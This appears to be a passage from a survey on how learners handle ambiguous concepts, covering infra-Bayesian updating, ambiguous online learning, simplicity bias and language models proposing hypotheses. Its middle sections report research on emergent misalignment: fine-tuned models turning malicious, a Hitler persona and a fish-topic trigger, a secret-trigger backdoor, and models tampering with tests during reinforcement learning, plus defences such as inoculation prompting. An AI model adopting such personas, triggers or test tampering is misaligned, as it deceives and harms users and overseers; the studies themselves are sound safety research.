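Sets of distributions cause trouble when the learner gets new information. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player names red or black, and wins £1 if the ball drawn is that colour or yellow. If the player names black, the probability of winning is 60/90 whatever the mixture. If the player names red, it is only 30/90 when there are no yellow balls, so the player plans to name black.

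The dealer now draws a ball and, before the player names a colour, announces that it isn't yellow. If the player updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, the probability of red is at least 1/3, while the probability of black could be 0 because there may be no black balls. The player switches to red, even though the plan already allowed for this announcement. A player who always switches swaps a guaranteed 67p for a guaranteed 33p.

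Infra-Bayesian updating avoids the switch by recording what the player would have won in the cases now ruled out. Each member of the set becomes a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a distribution, λ is its scale and b is an offset. The pair gives a reward f the value λ · E_μ(f) + b. If the urn has k black balls, the announcement adds (60 − k)/90, the probability of yellow before the announcement, to the offset. Naming black is then worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 60/90 for every k. Naming red is worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which falls to 30/90 when k is 60, so the player keeps to the plan. A final rescaling leaves the order of the two choices unchanged.

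In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It stores only the corner points of each set, which are enough to calculate the worst case. When every set has one member, it does ordinary Bayesian updating. On a problem with uncertainty that no probabilities describe, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. That is expected of an agent designed for the worst case, so the result mainly shows that a computer can carry out the calculations on very small problems.

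### Answers with more than one label

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, applies partial hypotheses to labels, leaving out probabilities. Each hypothesis h permits a set of labels h(x) for each input x, and the learner also answers with a set, α. If the true hypothesis is h* and the label that turns up is y, the answer is a success when

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The answer must include the label that occurs and exclude every label that the true hypothesis rules out. In the digit sequence, the right answer at an even position is {1}. Answering {0, 1} there is a mistake because the rule excludes 0. At an odd position, {0, 1} always succeeds, while {1} fails whenever the digit is 0. Kosoy's own example is a moving car. Physics determines where the car could be in the next moment, and the driver determines where it actually is.

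Kosoy proves that hypothesis classes fall into three groups, according to how many mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case over N rounds. The number of mistakes either never exceeds a fixed limit, grows roughly like √N, or grows in proportion to N. The √N case doesn't occur in ordinary online learning with one right answer per input.

To see where √N comes from, suppose that one unknown whole number always has the label 1 and every other number can have either label. The learner answers {0, 1} the first 100 times it sees a number and {1} after that, but if the number ever gets the label 0, the learner answers {0, 1} for it from then on. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 100 mistakes on the special number, all from answering {0, 1} when it should answer {1}. At most 99 other numbers can come up more than 100 times, and it makes at most one mistake on each. The total is below 200,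 and Kosoy proves that no learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

In other versions, the learner has to give only one acceptable answer. In *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), the learner sees one acceptable label after it answers. If it gave a different answer, it doesn't find out whether that answer was also acceptable. The total number of mistakes still has a proven limit if the true hypothesis is in the class. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also covers the agnostic case.

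### Why the learner has to risk being wrong

A label can't contradict a hypothesis on an input the hypothesis leaves open, so partial hypotheses are a poor fit for learners that answer only when all their candidates agree. Suppose the learner on the numbers 1 to 16 can limit each threshold rule to inputs up to some number, and the person means "4 to 14". No unrestricted threshold rule is true, but the rule "no below 4 and yes from 4, for inputs up to 14" is. The same rule limited to inputs up to 4 is also true, and it will fit every label the person gives. Because it leaves 5 open, a learner that waited for all its rules to agree would have to ask about 5 every time it came up, even after the person had labelled it.

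To be useful, the learner has to act on more specific hypotheses until something refutes them. It may then answer yes on 15, see that the label is no, and drop the rules that gave that answer. This corrects the original threshold learner's unanimous error, but only after the learner has made it, and only because it sees the correct label after every answer.

A learner can make many such mistakes. When each hypothesis gives one label per input, a learner with a million hypotheses makes at most 19 mistakes if it always gives the majority answer and drops the hypotheses that were wrong. When hypotheses are ambiguous, Kosoy's general limit is one less than the number of hypotheses, or 999,999 here, and some classes of hypotheses reach it over a long enough run.

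Learners that choose actions take similar risks. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a learner that starts with a narrow guess about which average outcomes are possible. It repeats the action with the best worst case within that guess. If the average outcome falls outside the guess, it widens the guess and chooses again. It widens the guess only about log T times over T rounds, and it never has to learn about outcomes that the environment doesn't produce. But it discovers that an outcome is possible by experiencing it, so this method doesn't protect it from catastrophes outside its guess.

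### Caution, computation and useful truths

Choosing for the worst case wastes opportunities. If the odd digits are 1 nine times out of ten, the learner that leaves them open gives up an average of 50p on each bet it declines. Its regret is still zero, because its hypothesis guaranteed nothing on those digits. Adding a stronger hypothesis, such as "each odd digit is 1 with probability at least 0.8", fixes this. If that hypothesis is true, the learner has to do at least as well as it guarantees. But the probability has to be at least 0.8 in every round, so a long-run average of 90 per cent wouldn't be enough.

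One could instead compare the learner with the best fixed course of action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy reject this standard because, for some reinforcement-learning problems, regret measured this way grows exponentially with episode length. They therefore accept a weaker guarantee that a learner can achieve.

Computation is another obstacle. Appel and Kosoy's algorithms are not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one with regret of about √T for when actions and outcomes both lie in round balls and the constraints are linear. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes instead form a simplex (the set of all lists of probabilities that add up to 1) or if the actions form a general polytope. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for someone who already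 knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

The most serious objection is that the weaker form of realizability can be trivial. "Anything can happen" is always true, so any class that includes it satisfies the assumption, but the resulting guarantee is worthless. The learner needs a true hypothesis that rules out enough to act on. One misprint at an even position would refute "every even digit is 1". A set of distributions can allow for a few misprints, but only if someone anticipates them. Kosoy leaves open the case in which no ambiguous hypothesis is true, and reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods don't work there.

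This theory also starts from a known reward function. In the papers by Appel, Kosoy and Pathak, the learner can calculate its reward from its action and the outcome, but it doesn't know how the world responds. A robot learning what a person wants doesn't know the reward function. A designer could count the person's ratings as outcomes, so that a partial hypothesis would cover how she rates some features of a movement and leave the rest open. But if it leaves open how she feels about coffee near her body, then in the worst case she gives the lowest rating to any route that passes her. If it leaves open enough other features, every route has the same worst case, and the robot has no reason to prefer one to another.

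## Concepts a network can represent but training passes over

A learner can miss the intended concept even when its class contains that concept. The learner that tried intervals from widest to narrowest stopped at "4 to 16" and never reached "4 to 14". The same can happen with large neural networks. A big enough network can compute every yes/no rule on the numbers 1 to 16, and a learner that treated all those rules alike would have to ask about every unlabelled number. A trained network gives an answer for each number anyway, because training returns one of the rules that fit the labelled examples, and it returns some rules far more often than others.

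The effective hypothesis class for data D can be defined as every rule h that training on D, from random starting parameters, reaches with probability above some small threshold. The class depends on the network, the training method, the data and the threshold. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found in 2021 that, for the networks they studied, the probability of training reaching h closely tracked the probability of getting h by drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the data. Both probabilities were much higher for simple rules.

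### Simplicity bias

Training tends to favor simple rules over complicated ones that fit the data equally well, a tendency called simplicity bias. It helps explain a result that puzzled many researchers in 2016. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers could fit completely random labels, yet did well on new images when trained on real labels. The networks' hypothesis classes excluded almost nothing, so something else must have led training to the useful rules.

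Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls that something a "soft inductive bias", a preference among rules that rules none of them out. His running example is a learner that fits a polynomial, a weighted sum of powers of x, while paying a penalty that rises with the power:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ²,

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ and γ is greater than 1.

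Suppose γ is 10 and the learner has to fit −1→−1, 0→0 and 1→1 exactly. Both y = x and y = x³ fit, but y = x has a penalty of 10 and y = x³ has a penalty of 1,000. The fit with the lowest penalty is 0.99x + 0.01x³, which gives 2.06 for the input 2. If the person meant x³, the right answer is 8, so the learner gets it wrong even though the intended concept was in its class and fitted every example.

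Adding parameters doesn't help. If the learner can use powers up to 15 instead of 3, its answer for the input 2 is still 2.06. A label for that input would help, since x³ is the only polynomial with powers up to 3 that passes through all four points. But this learner has only one rule, so it has no disagreement between rules to prompt it to request the label.

In neural networks, extra parameters may strengthen the preference for simple solutions. According to Wilson, large trained networks can often be compressed into less memory than small ones, and larger language models generate sequences with shorter descriptions. One suggested reason is that "flat" solutions, in which small changes to the parameters barely affect the fit, tend to be simple and take up a larger share of the possible settings as the network grows. Wilson regards the full explanation as an open question. Enlarging a network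 to make room for a complicated concept may therefore make training more likely to find a simple one instead.

The preference is useful on the whole. Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that no algorithm does well on every conceivable problem, but that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, which suits the biases of neural networks. Wilson also gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h satisfies

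error(h) ≤ error on the n examples + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where P(h) is the rule's prior weight. With a prior that halves for each extra bit of description, a 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples perfectly has an error rate of at most 5.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For a 100,000-bit rule the limit is 59 per cent, which is useless.

The guarantee is agnostic because the prior need not include the intended concept, and it covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. If brightness fits every tank photograph, its short description gives it a very tight bound. "Soviet tank" fits the same photographs but takes longer to describe, so the bound gives no reason to prefer it.

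### A broad trait from narrow data

Researchers can observe which of two concepts training produces by fine-tuning a language model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

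The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and a broad one, "be malicious". Two control datasets suggest that the apparent malice mattered. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

Training did not consistently produce the broad rule. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted rate of 20 per cent comes from eight questions that the researchers chose after seeing the answers. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

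In a later paper, Betley and colleagues used 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a favourite composer (Wagner). According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), all 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format, and the dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 behaved normally in ordinary conversation but became broadly misaligned when a question asked for the unusual format. With that format, it gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time in Dubiński and colleagues' runs. A model could have learned 90 separate preferences, but a single persona accounts for all the answers.

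### Forcing the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training favours the broad solution. For comparison, they needed a model that had learned only the narrow one, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice didn't produce it. They added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects, measured by the KL divergence between its outputs before and after fine-tuning. The resulting model gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally, which shows that the network could represent the narrow solution.

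They then compared the two solutions. The broad solution reached a lower loss on the training data for a change to the model of a given size, which they call efficiency. It was also more stable, meaning its loss rose less when they randomly perturbed it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by saying that the general solution is much easier to achieve. The narrow rule is probably less efficient because the model has to give bad advice and also confine it to medicine.

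Zhang and colleagues tested whether an easier intervention could reach a less harmful solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, the size of each training step. They looked for pairs of runs in which one both fitted the training data better and gave better-aligned answers. The largest gap between such runs shrank as they collected more answers, so it was probably noise. They point out that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that are all broadly misaligned. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset.

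Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that training can pass through something like the narrow rule before a model becomes misaligned. They compared how models trained on insecure code and the same models trained on secure code completed 240 sentence openings. Of 12 open models, only two became consistently misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the models they tested, misalignment increased with size (r = 0.67). In the runs that became misaligned, the model had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant. In one run of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came at step 8 of 40.

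They conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping early. But a "not significant" result could still include a small shift that the test was too weak to detect, and developers need a test for the broad trait to know when to stop. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment can also change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and calls the reason for such broad generalization "contested".

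### Naming the unwanted concept in a prompt

If the data fit two concepts, a sentence in the training prompt can change which one the model learns. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in a setting much like the tank story. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 2 or less. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

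Wichers and colleagues added an instruction to each training prompt telling the model to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, and left it out at test time. Telling the model to use this wrong rule during training made it less likely to use the rule afterwards, and the best version of the instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

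In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) explain the effect by how surprising the training data are. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capitals. When trained without an extra prompt, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on new questions that lacked that prompt, though it still often used capitals.

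This may be because the standard loss pushes a model towards the training answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. If a model would choose Spanish 1 per cent of the time, each Spanish example gives a push of 0.99. If the prompt raises that probability to 95 per cent, the push is only 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so training still changes it to produce them.

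The same method worked on emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts for three datasets, all three models became far less misaligned while still learning their narrow tasks. One dataset contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A control prompt similar to a successful one, but with no mention of errors in the code, did not reduce misalignment this way.

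The prompt seems to work through what the model already associates with its words. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The matching prompt for "Alice", who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly elicited the unwanted behaviour before training were generally the best inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no prompt elicited the behaviour, so they couldn't use elicitation to choose one. Small changes in wording can matter. In a test of whether a model agrees with users' wrong answers, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective.

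Later work extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for answers that pass a test. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that could cheat by tampering with the test. When an instruction pointed to this loophole, the models exploited it nearly 100 per cent of the time during training. The cheating almost disappeared once the researchers removed the instruction.

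### Removing a concept from the activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The method treats a concept as a direction in the space of activations. During fine-tuning, it removes the part of each activation h that lies along the concept's direction v, a vector of length 1:

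h′ = h − (h · v) v.

For example, removing the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves h′ = (0, 4). Training can't reduce the loss by using the removed direction, so the network has to fit the examples some other way. The researchers stop removing the direction once training ends.

To find the direction, researchers split activations into components, and a person then interprets them and picks the unwanted ones. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Schreiber and Goldstein object that people have to repeat the interpretation for every model, and that nobody had shown the method working across a wide range of model sizes.

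In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared concept ablation with other methods in nine settings, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. On average, concept ablation did worse than the best methods, and inoculation prompting and a related steering method did better than it did. The confidence intervals were wide, and the ranking varied between settings.

Their own method replaces the prompt with a small set of added weights, trained beforehand on examples of the unwanted trait. They keep these weights fixed while the model learns its task, then discard them. This works even when no prompt can elicit the trait. In one setting, the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher the model didn't know. The model learned the cipher despite inoculation prompting, but with the added weights it learned to speak French without reliably picking up the cipher.

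### Suppressed behaviour comes back

An inoculated model may still have the unwanted concept and use it only in some situations. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for uninoculated models. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at substantial rates. After inoculation with a different prompt, the persona returned only with prompts very close to that one.

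They found the same pattern in models trained on a mixture of good and bad data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, one in five of which was a fish recipe with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It had learned something like "be malicious when the subject is fish", rather than "poison fish recipes" or "be malicious". An audit limited to questions unrelated to fish would have missed this.

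The way developers generate the training data has some effect on how much misalignment returns with the inoculation prompt. With the prompt put back, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had been trained on obviously wrong answers it wrote itself, and 21.6 per cent if another model wrote them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt recovers more of the suppressed behaviour if it puts the network in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced.

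Attempted repairs have had mixed results. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that applying the prompt to only part of the data narrows the range of triggers and preserves more of the wanted traits. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a newly invented token in place of ordinary words, but every cue containing the token still raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the cue often did too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested another approach, fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents, and reports that it did not prevent the misalignment that comes from learning to cheat on tests.

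### What someone has to name

Inoculation and concept ablation both need a person to identify the unwanted concept, though a general description can be enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when the user's message contained a secret trigger. Telling the model in a prompt that it had an unusual behaviour when the message contained "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger, although the prompt named neither the trigger nor the behaviour. A prompt that mentioned only an unusual behaviour was much less effective.

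The penalty from Soligo, Turner and colleagues works without a description of the unwanted trait, but someone has to choose the inputs on which the model shouldn't change. It suppresses good generalization as well as bad. Riché and colleagues argue that such penalties appear to work well only when the wanted behaviour is narrow. When both traits were supposed to generalize, a penalty of this kind performed worst overall of the established methods they compared.

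These methods could give a network something like a version space. A designer could train one copy of the review model normally and another with the ambiance instruction, then run both without the instruction. The two would probably disagree about a review that praises the lighting and complains about everything else, and the designer could ask a person to score it. Training more copies normally might not help, because they could all rely on ambiance.

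But an inoculation prompt helps only if the designer already suspects the rival concept, in this case ambiance. In the tank story, someone who suspected brightness could write a prompt about it, or could simply photograph some American tanks in the sun. The prompt is most useful when such counterexamples are expensive or dangerous to collect.

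## Language models that propose candidate concepts in words

A language model can suggest rival concepts that a designer hasn't thought of by writing many different rules that would explain the same few examples. The hypothesis class could then include any concept a sentence can express, which should cover most concepts a person could have in mind, but in practice it contains only the rules the model writes.

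### Guessing a set from one number

The number game is a standard exercise in research on how people learn concepts. A person has a set of whole numbers from 1 to 100 in mind and reveals that 16 belongs to it. The learner gives this example to a language model and asks what the set might be. Suppose the model writes four rules: "powers of two", "square numbers", "numbers ending in 6" and "even numbers". A language model then translates each rule into a short program, and the computer runs the programs on all hundred numbers. The rules cover 7, 10, 10 and 50 numbers, respectively.

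The next step is to weigh the rules. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, gives each rule C a prior weight and multiplies it by the probability of each example X:

p(X|C) = (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100 if X is in C, and ε/100 if it isn't,

where |C| is how many numbers the rule covers and ε allows for the occasional stray example. If ε is negligible and the four rules start with equal weight, the example 16 leaves "powers of two" with about 39 per cent, "square numbers" and "numbers ending in 6" with 28 per cent each, and "even numbers" with 6 per cent. Smaller sets gain because a person choosing an example at random from fifty even numbers would seldom have hit on 16. If the person gives 8, 2 and 64 as well, only the powers of two and the even numbers survive, at odds of (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1.

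Instead of waiting for more examples, the learner can ask about a number. Most of these systems choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain(x) = H(Σ w_C · p(y|x, C)) − Σ w_C · H(p(y|x, C)),

where w_C is the weight of rule C, y is the person's answer about x, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. When every rule gives a definite yes or no, the second term is zero, so the best question is the one that splits the weight most evenly. After the single example 16, a good question is 8. Two of the rules, with 45 per cent of the weight, accept it, and the answer is worth 0.99 bits. Asking about 64 is worth 0.85 bits, and asking about 23 is worth nothing, since all four rules reject it.

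Suppose the person meant "multiples of 8", which the model didn't write, and answers every question truthfully. They say yes to 8, which leaves the powers of two and the even numbers. The learner asks about 10 to separate those, and the person says no. Only "powers of two" is left, so the learner stops asking, and it is wrong on eleven numbers, including 2 and 24. The threshold learner failed in the same way, but this system's hypothesis language could easily have expressed the right rule.

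### The first systems

Ellis was modelling human learning, so he mainly measured how closely the learner's judgements matched people's. On the number game, 50 to 100 sampled rules gave a very close fit to the average ratings of eight people after he tuned the prior on other human ratings, whereas an earlier model of the same game considered more than 5,000 hypotheses. He also used data from 1,596 people learning 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes. With 100 new rules for each batch of examples, the learner explained 81 per cent of the variation in their answers. A conventional program search that tried about a billion candidates fitted somewhat worse.

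The program search worked from 28 building blocks that a researcher had picked for these concepts. Ellis added two concepts that those blocks can't express, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". Sixteen people and the sentence-based learner both needed two batches of examples for the first concept. For the second, the people needed three and the learner needed four. This is good evidence that sentences widen the class of candidate concepts, because nobody had to foresee the new ones. But Ellis cautions that considering only the sampled rules is a good approximation if they account for much of the belief that a full search would assign. This condition is a softer form of realizability, and the learner can't check it from its own samples.

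Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, aimed for correct answers, whether or not they were human-like. Their main test was 100 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4 wrote 64 candidate rules for each puzzle, condensed them to eight, and wrote eight programs for each of those. The researchers ran the programs on the example grids, and GPT-4 revised the ones that failed, up to three times. This method solved 30 puzzles, compared with 17 when GPT-4 answered directly.

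Models have improved a great deal since then, but the results still show three steps at which the intended concept can be lost. The first is sampling, where a correct rule was among the 64 sampled rules for only 49 of the 100 puzzles. The second is translating rules into programs. When a person picked out the correct rule by hand, GPT-4 turned it into a correct program for 33 of those 49 puzzles. When Wang and colleagues used descriptions that people had written for all 100 puzzles, only 45 led to correct programs. The third is the condensing step, which sometimes left out the correct rule.

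Wang and colleagues found that, with a single exception, programs that fitted all the example grids also handled the new grid correctly. ARC is therefore a poor guide to ambiguous instructions. Its examples usually determine the rule, so the difficulty is finding any rule that fits, whereas in the number game several rules fit the examples.

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, used a similar loop on four sets of puzzles. In one set, the hidden rule turns a list of numbers into another list. GPT-4 solved 42 per cent of these tasks completely when it wrote a single rule, and 61 per cent when it wrote five at a time and revised the best one over up to three rounds. The gain depended on having a separate program apply the rules. On MiniSCAN, a tiny invented language of commands, the share of tasks solved fell from more than 80 per cent to almost zero when GPT-4 had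 to apply its own rules. A model that writes the right rule may still give wrong answers, so a learner that uses a language model instead of a program to judge each case risks the same errors.

GPT-4 also tended to make small revisions. In one case it changed "remove the value 2" to "remove 6 if it is present, and otherwise remove 2". This resembles recording an exception in Li, Chen and colleagues' environment, where an exception is sometimes the right response. But a learner that only patches its first idea can't reach the right rule if that idea is entirely wrong.

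*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes a system that plays Zendo, a game in which a player builds scenes out of coloured blocks and learns whether each scene obeys a hidden rule. The system chooses which scenes to build and keeps a small pool of candidate rules written as sentences. After each result, GPT-4 rewrites the rules that fit worst. After seven experiments, the system correctly classified an average of 6.55 out of eight new scenes, compared with 5.26 for people, 4.60 for a language model without the pool, and 4 for guessing. For the rule "the majority of blocks is red", which cannot be expressed in a formal language that researchers had designed for Zendo, people and the system each succeeded 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

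When the language model replaced the information-gain step and picked an experiment itself after seeing the pool of rules, the score fell to 4.72, which is worse than the 5.84 from random experiments. When the language model instead suggested ten experiments for the information-gain formula to choose from, the score was 6.55, the same as when the formula chose from ten random scenes. In this system, the language model was good at writing rules, but the formula was better at choosing experiments to test them.

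### Clarifying questions and the 2026 results

Later work applied the method to ordinary requests, where each hypothesis is something the user might want. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) define task ambiguity formally and choose the question that gives the most information about an explicit list of candidate solutions. They report that this clarifies a task more effectively than having the model reason only about which question to ask.

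*BED-LLM* (2025) follows a similar plan and drops hypotheses that conflict with the conversation so far. It also keeps the second term of the gain formula, which disappears if every hypothesis fixes the answer. In practice, what a person wants often doesn't fully determine their answer. Suppose an assistant helping someone choose a shampoo asks "Do you like to try new things?", and the person is equally likely to say yes or no whichever bottle they want. Both terms are then one bit, so the gain is correctly zero.

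By 2026 researchers were building this step into assistants that carry out tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports an average success rate 3.7 per cent higher than its baselines, with about 0.3 extra steps per task. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the language model lists a limited number of interpretations of an ambiguous question, then scores from 0 to 10 how well the user's reply fits each one. The scores serve as log-probabilities, so only the differences between them matter. Scores of 1, 1 and 2 therefore change the learner's beliefs in the same way as 8, 8 and 9, although the first set suggests that the user meant something that isn't on the list. A designer could catch such cases by checking the raw scores before the learner converts them to relative weights.

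In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) report the strongest of these results for hypotheses in words. Each hypothesis in their system is a sentence paired with a Python program. Shorter sentences get more prior weight, and the program determines how well the hypothesis fits the examples. They tested the system on 250 list functions, which had taken years of engineering to model. With only five proposals at a time, its accuracy from function to function matched people's far better than that of a specialised search through 500,000 programs. The language model on its own neither solved the tasks nor matched the human results.

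The system built by Piriyakulkij and colleagues also reproduced a human weakness, sensitivity to the order of examples. In one version of the number game, people who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order tend to settle on "numbers around 30". If 31 comes near the end, they tend to ignore it and settle on multiples of three. The system did the same, and when its pool was cut from 70 hypotheses to 20, it behaved like people who were memorising other numbers at the same time. A version space would end up the same in either order, but a learner with a small pool can lose the intended concept because of when an example arrived.

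Psychological models aim to match people in this way, but doing so can both help and hurt a system that takes instructions. In the Zendo experiments of 2024, a version whose rules only had to hold most of the time predicted people's mistakes better than the strict version did, and it scored 5.35 against the strict version's 6.55. A learner that makes human mistakes may be good at guessing what a typical person would conclude from the examples, but it has to find the concept that the person giving the instructions already has in mind.

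Piriyakulkij and colleagues also had the system ask shoppers questions. Its questions were more informative than those of a language model that reasoned before asking, so it had a better chance of finding the product the shopper wanted. This test assumed realizability, because they gave the system a complete list of products that always included the right one.

### How often the right rule is in the sample

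If each independent sample has a probability p of being the right rule, then k samples all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^k.

As with random audits, a 95 per cent chance of finding the rule takes about 3/p samples. The formula underestimates the number needed when p varies from task to task, as it will if the model has blind spots. The last row of the table describes a model that finds the right rule in 10 per cent of samples on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Its average p is 5 per cent, the same as in the second row.

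| Chance that one sample is right | Missed after 5 samples | After 64 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 5% | 77% | 4% | almost never |
| 1% | 95% | 53% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 94% | 61% |
| 10% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Any variation in p has this effect, because extra samples on easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones. Either explanation could account for the 51 ARC puzzles for which GPT-4 never wrote a correct rule. If the chance was the same for every puzzle, it was about 1 per cent, and drawing 256 samples would have cut the misses to about seven. If GPT-4 couldn't recognize the pattern in those puzzles, no number of samples would have helped. Wang and colleagues noticed that it had trouble with complex shapes and with relationships such as one shape containing another, which suggests that more samples wouldn't have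 helped with at least some of the misses.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, tested language models on problems small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits. Their measure, recovery, is the share of those hypotheses that the model finds. If the person is equally likely to have meant any of them, recovery is also the chance that the model's sample includes the intended concept.

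One task shows a model which squares of a grid have blocks on them, seen from above, and asks how high the stacks might be. Three stacks of one to five blocks each, for example, allow 125 possible answers. For problems of that size, Chen and colleagues drew 125 proposals from each model. Every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 was valid, but the models found only 75, 65 and 79 per cent of the possible answers, respectively. Making 125 random picks from the possible answers would find about 63 per cent. The models did far better on small problems, and GPT-5 found nearly all the answers when there were 27. The test includes no model released in 2026, and newer ones may find more.

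The models repeat themselves because their proposals cluster around a few favourites. If K favourites take a share α of the probability, then N samples contain on average at most

K + N(1 − α)

different hypotheses. With ten favourites that take 99 per cent, a hundred samples yield at most eleven.

Sampling more proposals didn't reliably fix this. Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals for three models on the hardest task, in which the model writes logical formulas that could explain how two parents' traits determine their offspring's. Recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 and fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing how random the sampling was made little difference.

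The models share a bias towards simple hypotheses. In one comparison on the formula task, none of the seven models wrote a valid formula with more than three operators. This probably overstates the harm. The formulas take two yes/no inputs, which allow only 16 distinct rules, so a missing long formula may give the same answers as a short one the model found. But if a person means "4 to 14, except 9", no shorter rule matches the concept, and a model that favours short rules is likely to miss it. Asking for formulas of each length in turn helped some models. Grok 4 then found 17 per cent of the long ones, but three of the seven models recovered fewer formulas overall, and one fell from 26 per cent to 6.

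Tasks that need several hypotheses at once are harder still. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), models had to explain observations about categories arranged in a tree. When the tree grew from one level to two, the average number of hypotheses needed rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, but the accuracy of every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80 per cent to below 50.

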